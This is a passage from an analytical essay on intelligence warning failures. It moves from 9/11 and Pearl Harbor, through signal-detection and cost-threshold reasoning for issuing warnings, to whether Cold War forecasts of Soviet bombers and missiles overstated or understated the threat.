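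The missing estimate mattered most for judging the scale of the threat. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, all of them overseas. Clarke wrote to Rice on 4 September that some people in government implicitly treated it as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months, while others saw it as the vanguard of radical Islam, and that nobody had settled which view was right. A new estimate could have made officials debate the question openly. It probably would not have got the answer right, because even Clarke, when he asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

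The Commission's other complaint about imagination is stronger. Since Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed a routine for anticipating surprise attacks. They would think through how an enemy might attack, list the signs of each method, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. The Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. If it had, the Commission argued, it would have realised that terrorists would need a suicidal pilot able to fly a large jet, and it would have treated flight training as a sign to look for. The people who received the Phoenix memo and the news of Moussaoui's arrest would then have recognised their significance.

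FAA analysts considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" about freeing prisoners. They assumed that al-Qaeda wanted what earlier hijackers had wanted, much as Israeli analysts before 1973 assumed that Sadat wanted a war he could win.

### Pillar's objection

Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, rejects most of this. In *Paul R. Pillar's "Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy"*, a short account of his book, he writes that the attack came "despite strong strategic warning from intelligence" (Pillar, 2011). According to a review in the CIA's journal, the book calls the agencies' early identification of al-Qaeda and their years of reporting on it "a model of how strategic warning ought to work" (George, *In Defense of Irrelevance*). Pillar accuses the Commission's staff of ignoring many reports on al-Qaeda and dwelling on the absence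 of an estimate. George adds that no policymaker had thought it necessary to request one.

Pillar also disputes the usual explanation of the watchlist failure. In *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest, he argues that the procedures already existed and that officers either used them carelessly or were so swamped by irrelevant reports that a moment's inattention was enough for them to miss the one that mattered. This is close to Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor. It is a good argument against the new bureaucracy the Commission proposed, but in making it Pillar concedes that the CIA made a serious mistake.

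Pillar was defending his own unit. He told Congress in his *Statement of Paul R. Pillar to the Joint Inquiry* (2002) that he had been chief of assessments and then deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center. The Commission quotes an unnamed head of analysis at the center, apparently Pillar, who wrote a few months before the attacks that it would be "a mistake to redefine counterterrorism" around catastrophic terrorism, since most terrorism was not of that kind. The claim about frequency was correct and still is. But like the Foreign Office man who forecast peace every year, the analyst gave too little weight to the rare case that would do most of the damage.

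A narrower version of his objection still holds. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission that they had understood bin Laden was dangerous, so it is hard to argue that the agencies had failed to tell them. The Commission also said less about analysis than its criticisms might suggest. Schmitt's *Truth to Power?* counts perhaps half a dozen pages on it in a report of nearly five hundred. Pillar is right that the agencies warned of an attack, but they did not adequately convey how large it could be, which probably made the warning easier not to act on.

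### The cost of acting

Betts argued in 1978 that policymakers share the blame when a warning fails. Trujillo, in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, applies the theory to 2001 and notes that Betts considered communication breakdowns, including the difficulty of convincing policymakers, the most common cause of failure. Precautions cost money and can lead to deaths or lost political support. A leader who hears a warning but judges the precautions not worth taking has made a policy decision, and if the attack comes, the failure is at least as much one of policy as of intelligence. Seet, in *Did the Terrorist Attacks of 11 September 2001 Confirm the Thesis ...?*, credits the agencies with political and strategic warning and faults them for the missing tactical warning, but considers the policy response just as much to blame.

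This fits American policy towards Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its camps. Officials under both presidents regarded an invasion as practically inconceivable. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed as many as 13 options for strikes and recommended none. The attack on the *Cole* killed 17 sailors in October 2000, and neither president retaliated for it before September 2001. The people who made these choices knew about the threat, and given what al-Qaeda had done so far, the choices were not obviously foolish. Clarke, who had pressed for stronger action, admitted that his proposals would not have prevented the attacks even if Bush had adopted them at once.

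Betts's argument fits the domestic failures less well, because officials never weighed the drawbacks of acting. The FAA could have expanded its no-fly lists or told crews to expect a different kind of hijacker, both much smaller steps than going to war. Instead, it mentioned suicide hijackings in a presentation to airlines and added that "fortunately" no group seemed to be considering them. According to one of Clarke's staff, the agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for terrorist threats, but the domestic agencies had no plan and the White House did not tell them to make one. Rice believed that the FBI had ordered all 56 of its field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the Commission could find no such order.

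### Had earlier alarms dulled the response?

Clarke testified that warnings of terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. Almost all must have come to nothing, since al-Qaeda had carried out only a few attacks on Americans, and searches for such rare events produce mostly false leads. The sources also varied enormously in quality, and only about one in ten volunteers who walked into an American embassy or similar post offering information about terrorists had anything useful to say.

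Some of the supposed false alarms may have been real plots that failed or were postponed. Foreign governments detained several operatives that summer, perhaps averting attacks on two or three American embassies, and there was evidence that heightened security had delayed other attacks. Conversely, messages intercepted on 10 September, in which speakers said that "tomorrow is zero hour", may not have been the missed warning of the hijackings that they later seemed to be. Further intelligence suggested that the speakers were discussing an offensive inside Afghanistan.

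There is some evidence of fatigue. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was only testing American reactions. A former chief of the Counterterrorist Center recalled that many friendly foreign services, especially some European ones, "frankly thought we were crazy". Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, said Ashcroft told him after two briefings that he did not want to hear about the threats any more. Ashcroft denies this. The trail of Mihdhar and Hazmi had gone cold in January 2000, just after an exhausting millennium alert, and the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit thought his staff might have slackened after the alert.

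But false alarms seem to have done less harm than at Pearl Harbor or in Israel in 1973. When 4 July passed without an attack, Clarke's interagency group kept the alert in place. On 27 July he reported that the surge in threat reports had stopped, but he urged the White House to stay ready because another report said al-Qaeda had only postponed an attack. A week later an advisory concluded that the threat would probably continue indefinitely. The FBI's field offices had hardly been alarmed in the first place. The Commission found little evidence that concern about the threat had reached agents outside New York.

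The millennium alert had gone much better. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 terrorists, and an American customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border for the Los Angeles plot. Both stories were on the evening news. The FBI shared information it normally kept to itself, and airport managers and local police saw intelligence they had never seen before. It helped that people were already nervous about computer failures at the new year. But there was also a specific suspect, caught with explosives in his car, which supports Dahl's view that people act more readily on precise intelligence than on general warnings. In August 2001 the FBI had Moussaoui in custody, but the public did not hear of him.

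### Which agencies were reassuring?

The CIA's leaders and analysts expected al-Qaeda to attack, and if anything expected it too early. They erred toward reassurance about the attack's location, since most of their reports pointed overseas, and about its size. Small Wars Journal likewise faults the Clinton and Bush administrations for underestimating the threat's potential despite the warnings they received. The FAA and FBI headquarters were the most clearly complacent. Like the army and navy in Hawaii in 1941, they had other main jobs. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that governments tend to underrate dangers they have not yet experienced than that warning agencies do.

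Complacency about terrorism could also coexist with exaggeration of other threats. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (2002) argued that partisan agendas had distorted national threat assessments in the preceding years and drawn resources towards the wrong dangers. A year after the attacks, the same intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes.

The CIA may also deserve less credit for its alarm than Pillar gives it. The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain that the dramatic reports of summer 2001 were connected to the September plot. If the reports mostly concerned attacks planned for other countries, Tenet was right to be frightened but was expecting a different attack.

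## How can a biased agency be told from a cautious or unlucky one?

In the summer of 2001 the CIA warned repeatedly of al-Qaeda attacks but did not foresee the one that came. Critics could blame alarmism, complacency or bad luck. A biased agency consistently overestimates or underestimates the odds. For example, dangers it gives a 20 per cent chance might happen only 5 per cent of the time. A cautious agency gets the odds about right but warns even when they are low, because it thinks a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. An unlucky agency gets the odds right and sets a sensible threshold for warning, but an unlikely event happens anyway. A single failure could fit any of these descriptions, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

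### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft by radar. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends it for scoring intelligence forecasts. The theory is built for cases where the same evidence can appear whether or not there is danger. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the example of glaucoma, a disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who knows only the pressure will make mistakes between 10 and 40, whatever cut-off she picks. A lower cut-off finds more disease but also flags more healthy eyes. Analysts have the same problem with troop movements, which look much alike before an attack and before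 an exercise.

Two numbers describe the results. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that the agency warns about, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet cases in which it warns anyway. Statisticians measure skill by converting each rate into standard deviations, written z, and subtracting:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Guessing gives a d′ of zero. In another illustration from Swets and colleagues, doctors order more tests whenever an X-ray suggests at least a 5 per cent chance of breast cancer. They catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2 per cent instead, they catch 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. The doctors' skill is nearly the same under both policies, with a d′ of 1.68 under the first and 1.64 under the second. The second policy looks far more alarmist because the doctors have lowered their threshold for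 ordering tests.

Public blame can also shift an agency's threshold for warning. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe an "accountability ping-pong" in which critics attack an agency for a miss, the agency starts warning more readily, and other critics then attack it for crying wolf. These shifts don't make the agency any better at telling whether a threat exists. In a naval example McClelland suggests, the frigate USS *Stark* failed to detect two Iraqi missiles in May 1987, and they killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders in the Gulf readier to fire, which is plausible, though two incidents can't prove it.

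### When should an agency warn?

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the agency warns, there is a 1 − p chance that no attack was coming, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Warning is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

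warn when p > F/(F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should warn whenever the probability of the threat is above 50 per cent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and at 99 times it falls to 1 per cent. This rule is a simple case of a more general formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published in 1954 and that Swets and colleagues reproduce. It follows that waiting for near certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is far worse than a miss. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) criticises the habit of waiting until a warning is beyond doubt, using Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war as examples.

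The rule assumes that a correct warning costs nothing and prevents all the harm. If the defenders have to pay for a mobilisation whether or not an attack is coming, the threshold becomes F/M, which is almost the same when M is much larger than F. If a warning would prevent only half the damage, M should include only that half. F is also hard to estimate, because a false alarm can make people doubt the next warning as well as wasting money.

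In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo thinks the navy would probably have dispersed the fleet if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that an attack on Pearl Harbor was even 10 per cent likely. At that probability, dispersal was worthwhile under the rule if losing ships at anchor would be at least nine times as bad as sending them to sea for nothing, and it surely would have been. But Grabo, a warning analyst for thirty years, also rejects the idea that analysts should always assume the worst, because people would stop believing them.

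These two positions are compatible. An agency can accurately report a 10 per cent chance of danger and still urge precautions. If it reports 60 per cent to get those precautions, it has inflated the threat. Tetlock and Mellers make the same distinction in discussing Vice President Dick Cheney, who reportedly would not tolerate even a 1 per cent chance of missing Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. They argue that officials who hold such a view may defend it in public but should not press analysts for higher estimates.

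### A thousand months of warnings

Suppose that every month for 1,000 months, or about 83 years, an agency judges whether a neighbouring state will attack. Attacks occur in 1 per cent of months, so there are 10. The agency predicts 9 of them and misses 1. It also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the 990 quiet months, or about 50 times. Only 9 of its roughly 59 warnings, or about 15 per cent, come true.

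A critic could truthfully say that 85 per cent of the agency's warnings were false. That share is high mainly because attacks are rare, so there are 99 chances of a false alarm for every chance of a miss. McClelland makes the same point with a drug test that catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If 2 per cent of a company's staff use drugs, only 28 per cent of those who test positive are users.

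The table compares the agency with two others that have the same skill (a d′ of about 2.9) but different thresholds. It assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The hits and misses are averages. The costs count one false alarm as 1 and are rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Strict agency | Agency in the example | Lenient agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
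| Hits | 7.26 | 9 | 9.81 |
| Misses | 2.74 | 1 | 0.19 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 | 198 |
| Warnings that come true | 42% | 15% | 5% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 60 | 170 | 110 | 210 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 500 | 1,380 | 550 | 290 |

The strict agency does best if a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. The agency in the example does best at 60 times but is not cautious enough at 500. On these assumptions, its record is the best it could achieve when a miss is about 58 times as bad as a false alarm, which means it warns whenever the chance of attack, given the evidence, is at least 1/59, or 1.7 per cent. Its warnings come true 15 per cent of the time because most of them rest on evidence stronger than this minimum.

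A ratio of 58 to 1 seems modest for a surprise attack that could kill thousands, but it would be high for a border raid if every warning meant calling up the reserves. Historians can work out the ratio that would justify any record of warnings and ask whether it was reasonable. They need the analysts' probabilities as well as the warnings to tell whether the analysts had such a ratio in mind or simply overrated the danger.

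Counting correct judgments doesn't help either. The agency is right in 949 months out of 1,000, but it would have been right in 990 if it had never warned.

Even over 83 years, luck can distort an agency's record. An agency that catches 90 per cent of attacks on average still has about a 7 per cent chance of missing three or more out of ten. One that catches only 70 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of missing no more than one. Ten attacks are therefore too few to tell the two apart reliably. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because there are 990 quiet months.

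### The rule applied to Pearl Harbor

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a much more elaborate version of the threshold rule and tried it on Pearl Harbor. They imagined an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division who divides the Pacific into triangles and, from 27 November 1941, works out every twelve hours how likely the Japanese carriers are to be in each one. At first she is sure that they are in home waters. She gives Manila Bay about an 86 per cent chance of being their next target, and Oahu about 10 per cent.

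Each half-day of radio silence changes these odds. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that silence was more likely if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the open ocean than if they were close to a target. Manila is much nearer to Japan than Oahu is, so as the silence continued without an attack, an immediate strike on Manila became less likely and a longer voyage to Oahu more likely. Naval intelligence had treated the same silence as a sign that the carriers were in port.

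Even so, an attack on Oahu never became probable in the model. Its estimate was about 0.5 per cent on 5 December for an attack within four days, and 2.5 per cent on 6 December for an attack within a week. Yet it recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the chance was too small to be visible on the paper's graph. The paper had set the loss from a missed strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. With a ratio of 100,000 to 1, almost any chance of attack justifies an alert.

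Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that they based these costs only on their "sense of history", and that the date of the alert is very sensitive to them. By the simple rule, a half-per-cent chance justifies an alert only if a miss costs about 200 times as much as a false alarm. An analyst who thought the right ratio was 100 could have followed the evidence correctly, issued no alert on 5 December and been unlucky.

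The model also can't show how many false alarms its threshold would have caused. It assumes that an attack will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. It also treats the drawbacks of an alert as fixed, although General Short's full alert in July 1941 seems to have made later warnings less convincing. The model does give good reason to think that the navy could have justified precautions without believing an attack on Oahu was likely.

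### When the estimate is a quantity

Many estimates concern a number or a date instead of an event, and costs matter there too. Suppose a government has to decide how many enemy bombers to prepare for. Each bomber it fails to expect costs three times as much as each bomber it expects that does not exist. Start with a low planning figure and raise it by one. If the true number is lower, the extra preparation wastes 1, and if the true number is higher, it saves 3. The planner should keep raising the figure until the two balance. Writing P for the probability that the true number is below the figure, that happens when:

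P × 1 = (1 − P) × 3, so P = 0.75

The best single figure to plan on is therefore the 75th percentile, the number that has a 75 per cent chance of exceeding the truth. If analysts think all totals between 100 and 200 bombers are equally likely, their middle estimate is 150, but the government should plan for 175. The average loss from error is then 37.5, compared with 50 if it plans for 150.

A perfectly calibrated agency that published only its planning figures would overestimate three times in four over many such estimates, and a critic who counted the overestimates would accuse it of bias. To tell whether it was biased, the critic would have to know whether each figure was meant as a middle estimate or a safe one, and agencies often don't say. If the agency claimed to publish middle estimates, about half should be too high. If it claimed to publish 75th percentiles and 95 per cent were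 too high, it was exaggerating by its own standard.

An estimate with a safety margin can also err toward reassurance. Gordon Arneson described the American estimate of July 1949 as cautious, allowing for quick Soviet progress, yet the date it gave was still too late. One such error could be bad luck, since an estimate set at the 75th percentile should fall short a quarter of the time. Agencies could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the middle estimate and the range, and leaving policymakers to add the margin.

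### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember Pearl Harbor and the October 1973 war because those attacks came as surprises. Almost every case in a collection of surprise attacks will be an error toward reassurance, whichever agency made it. In the thousand-month example, a historian who wrote only about disasters would study the single miss and might never mention the 50 false alarms. If the strict and lenient agencies each had one famous miss, a book about those misses would make both agencies look equally complacent.

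A critic who collects only false alarms makes the opposite mistake. McClelland complains that the public judges American intelligence in this century largely by one missed threat, the September 11 attacks, and one false alarm, the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Nobody gives the agencies credit for all the countries they correctly judged not to have such weapons.

Secrecy hides many successful warnings, but it can also hide false alarms and minor misses, so agencies can't assume that their full record would look better than the public one.

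A warning that stops an attack looks like a false alarm, and this can change the count a good deal. Suppose the defender in the thousand-month example mobilises after every warning, and the attacker therefore calls off three of the nine attacks the agency foresaw. The record now shows 6 hits, 1 miss and about 53 false alarms, and the share of warnings that come true falls from 15 to 10 per cent. If mobilising had stopped all nine, the only attack on record would be the one the agency missed.

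Attackers also change their plans for reasons of their own. In the winter of 1939–40 Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings of this attack came from the deputy to the head of German military intelligence, who was secretly informing the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. As Grabo points out, these warnings were valid when he gave them, but they looked false a few days later. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces. Historians still disagree about whether Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 was also a response to a real plan of attack that was later changed.

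Hindsight distorts judgments even when the documents survive. People who know what happened find it hard to recall how confusing the evidence was beforehand. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites research by Tetlock in which political experts misremembered their own forecasts by about 10 to 15 percentage points, toward what had happened. An expert who had given an event a 60 per cent chance might remember saying 70 if it happened and 50 if it did not. Investigators also have time to read reports that nobody had translated or passed on before the attack, so they can easily overestimate what analysts knew.

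Readers can make an estimate seem more certain after the fact in the same way. Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* discusses the estimate of 19 September 1962 on Soviet missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had advised the president "without reservation" that the Soviet Union would not make Cuba a strategic base. Smith, who worked on such estimates for the CIA, says the analysts never called the missiles improbable and that their discussion was laboured and inconclusive. But he admits that the text as a whole gave readers the impression that the Soviets would probably not send missiles. Kennedy therefore overstated the analysts' certainty but was right about which way they leaned.

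### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a full set of judgments, including those from quiet months, chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes. It also needs a fixed definition of a warning, though Proctor (2024) finds surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence agencies on how to define the term. The predicted event must be defined just as clearly. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that a forecast should be precise enough for an imaginary clairvoyant to say whether it comes true without asking what it means.

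The test then needs probabilities, which agencies have been reluctant to give. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates. The estimates included a standard page explaining words such as "unlikely" and "probably", but analysts seldom used those words and much more often wrote "could", which nobody can score. Lehner and colleagues partly got round this by asking five people to read a 2007 estimate on Iraq and put a probability on its statement that outside actors were not likely to be a major driver of violence. The answers ranged from 70 to 85 per cent, close enough to average. Widely differing answers would have shown that the forecast was nearly meaningless.

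Someone other than the forecaster must judge what happened, without knowing what the agency predicted. Lehner and colleagues used experts who had not seen the forecasts. On the Iraq statement, one expert judged it definitely false and another could not answer. Random errors in these judgments do fairly little harm in a large sample. Prevented attacks do more harm because they all bias the count in the same direction, by making correct warnings look like false alarms. Testers should therefore record what the defender did after each warning and, where they can, check the attacker's own archives for a cancelled plan.

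Given the agency's probabilities and the outcomes, testing for bias is fairly simple. Testers group all the events that the agency put at about 20 per cent and count how many happened. If far fewer than a fifth did, the agency erred toward alarm, and if far more did, it erred toward reassurance. A cautious agency will pass this test however often it warns. To judge its threshold too, testers need the values of F and M, preferably written down before the outcome by the officials the agency serves. Officials may refuse because, as Tetlock and Mellers observe, few politicians want to admit that they would accept any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, although tolerating no misses would mean putting up with endless false alarms.

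Smith doubted that anyone could keep such a score. He tried to do it for the CIA's estimates and gave up. There had been 1,200 to 1,500 of them since 1950, which he reckoned contained at least 25,000 judgments. Many were impossible to check, and others depended on American actions that never took place. Most of the rest were so easy that getting even 95 per cent right would not have been impressive. These are good reasons to distrust a single percentage, but they do not rule out testing calibration on a narrower set of questions. Testers can reduce the effect of easy questions by counting only how much the agency improves on a simple rule, such as forecasting that nothing will change.

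## Did American forecasts overstate or understate Soviet forces?

For much of the Cold War, American officials forecast how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have in a few years. From 1960 satellites increasingly let them count the weapons, so outsiders can check these forecasts more easily than most. Some people cite the forecasts as proof that agencies inflate threats, and others as proof that agencies play threats down. The strongest evidence of inflation comes from the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s.

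### The bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957, National Intelligence Estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. It never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. In 1954, analysts also forecast 850 tankers for the medium bombers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had never practised refuelling in the air. It acquired only about 70. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff blames the overestimates on a lack of information and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviets would think they needed.

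The US Air Force supplied the bomber projections, and the CIA at first accepted them. CIA analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories in photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, and by 1958 they had shown that the bomber gap had been overstated.

Even in the 1950s, the agencies erred in both directions. They expected too many heavy bombers and too few medium ones. They overestimated the growth of the submarine fleet and underestimated the production of uranium-235. Their figures for Soviet military manpower were too low early in the decade and too high by the end. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs ready for use, but according to Garthoff, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

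### The missile gap

Between 1954 and March 1957, American agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to become operational in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, the agencies forecast in a special estimate that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when they actually had four.

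The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains part of the confusion: early estimates were of how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, but people compared them with how many the United States planned to deploy. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimate was now based on what the Soviets would probably do.

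Senators were suspicious of the change. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired two of the committees involved, called in the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. *Closing the Missile Gap*, by Parkinson and Potter, calls the hearing the roughest of the controversy. The senators feared that the CIA had become complacent, but its new forecast for mid-1961, 140 to 200 launchers, was still at least 35 times too high.

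The agencies disagreed sharply with one another. The table gives their successive forecasts of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The true number was 91.

| Forecaster | February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (August 1960: CIA director's choice) | 350–450 | 400 | 150–300 |
| Air Force | 640 | 700 | 550 |
| State Department | – | 400–700 | 200–450 |
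| Army and Navy | Low end of main estimate | 200 | 100–200 |

Every forecast was too high, but the Army and Navy came much closer than the Air Force. The Air Force had the most to gain from forecasting a large Soviet missile force, since it was competing for money to build American bombers and missiles. Its intelligence chief also thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, while most other agencies thought cost and risk would make it settle for less.

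These theories affected how analysts read the evidence. The Soviets tested few ICBMs for a long stretch of 1958 and 1959. The Air Force took this to mean that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical trouble.

The agencies also argued about why nobody could find any launch sites. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Air Force replied that American planes had not yet photographed much of the Soviet Union. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, estimated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles would take as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, which should have left plenty of signs.

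That argument was good but not conclusive. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* points out that the analysts had to prove a negative, which required pictures of every place where the missiles might be. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960 was supposed to photograph two of the most likely sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The flights over the Soviet Union stopped after its loss.

Satellites replaced the U-2 flights within months. In August 1960 the first fully successful mission of the CIA's Corona satellite programme returned more usable photography than all 24 flights together. The next spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. Photographs taken that June and July identified two ICBM complexes, and wider coverage showed that many suspected sites had been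 misidentified or barely started. On 21 September 1961 a new estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force still expected a much faster build-up.

The Soviets had deployed so few because their first ICBM, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was enormous and could not stay fueled for long, so they decided to wait for a smaller successor. American analysts had solid evidence of continued SS-6 tests and wrongly inferred that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and a CIA paper stated this as fact that June.

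American forecasters underestimated the number of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. Albert Wohlstetter, in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), writes that they expected far too few medium- and intermediate-range launchers by 1963, and that this shortfall roughly cancelled out their overestimate of ICBMs. If so, they had the total number of Soviet missiles about right but were wrong about which continent most of them threatened.

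### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter wanted to test a belief then common among writers on arms control, that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race by itself. He complained that people constantly repeated this claim but nobody had compared the forecasts with the results.

He collected the long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers made in the Defense Secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1971. He left out short-term predictions that covered little more than launchers already under construction. Each of the remaining 51 predictions gave a low and a high figure for a date no later than mid-1972. He compared these figures with American counts of what the Soviets had deployed by then.

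In February 1962, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. The true number was about 570, inside the range but above its midpoint of 500. The table gives the results for all 51 predictions.

| | ICBMs | Submarine-launched missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
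| Low figure above reality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint above reality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High figure above reality | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Average ratio of midpoint to reality | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 | – |

The true number exceeded even the high figure 42 times out of 51. The errors were largest for ICBMs, where the midpoint of the forecast range was on average a third too low, and much smaller for heavy bombers, which officials kept expecting the Soviets to retire.

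These ratios make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because a prediction of the total includes weapons that already exist. Wohlstetter later illustrated the problem with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that an enemy will add 10 missiles, when it always adds 100. In the first year he predicts 10 and the true total is 100, a ratio of 0.10. In the tenth year the enemy already has 900, so he predicts 910 and the true total is 1,000, a ratio of 0.91. The ratio rises even though his forecast is 90 missiles too low every year.

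Wohlstetter therefore also compared the predicted increase with the actual one, after allowing for launchers that the Americans knew the Soviets had started building. At the midpoints of the forecasts, the predicted increase was only 33 per cent of the actual increase for ICBMs and 47 per cent for submarine-launched missiles.

A 1976 essay by Wohlstetter, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), showed that the ICBM forecasts had been getting worse. The midpoint of McNamara's 1964 forecast for mid-1967 was 120 launchers too low, a bigger miss than in 1962, and his 1965 forecast for the same date was lower still. By the autumn of 1964 even the Air Force had begun to underestimate, with its highest figures for the more distant years falling below what the Soviets went on to build.

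Wohlstetter thought officials were partly overcorrecting for the missile gap. When McNamara presented the 1964 forecast, he warned Congress to bear in mind that "we have consistently overestimated Soviet ICBM strength". Many officials also assumed that the Soviets, like some American strategists, thought a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities would be enough to deter an attack. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's, but by 1971 the Soviets had more missiles than the United States.

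### How much does the test prove?

The 51 predictions are far from independent. McNamara and his successors repeatedly forecast overlapping years, usually from the same beliefs about Soviet aims, so a single Soviet decision to keep building could make many forecasts too low. If the predictions were 51 separate tosses of a fair coin, the chance of only two midpoints being too high would be less than one in a trillion. If they amount to four judgments, one for each type of weapon, the chance of all four being too low is one in sixteen. These forecasts were clearly too low overall, but they are weak evidence of a permanent tendency to underestimate.

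The predictions also came from Defense Secretary McNamara, not directly from the intelligence agencies. Wohlstetter chose them because they were precise and because McNamara used them to justify his budget. According to Wohlstetter, McNamara had assured Congress that his high figures were above the highest in the national estimates. If so, the agencies' own forecasts must also have been too low, and the Air Force figures support this. But McNamara was using the forecasts to resist the armed services' demands for more weapons, so he had a motive to prefer low ones.

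The result depends most on the starting date. A test that began in 1957 and ended in 1961 would have produced the opposite result for ICBMs, since every forecast in the first table was too high. Wohlstetter replied, correctly, that the underestimates lasted much longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, but the missile gap was proportionally a much larger error. The 1957 estimate allowed for up to 125 times as many ICBMs as the Soviets had in mid-1961, whereas the midpoints of later estimates were on average a third too low. The two errors are closer in absolute terms, because a third of the roughly 1,250 ICBMs the Soviets had in 1970 is more than 400 missiles.

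Two advocates of arms control, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, replied to Wohlstetter in the magazine that printed his second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*. They said he was attacking a straw man, because no serious analyst believed that the United States invariably overestimated anything. But Wohlstetter's 1976 essay quoted Stone himself as having written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

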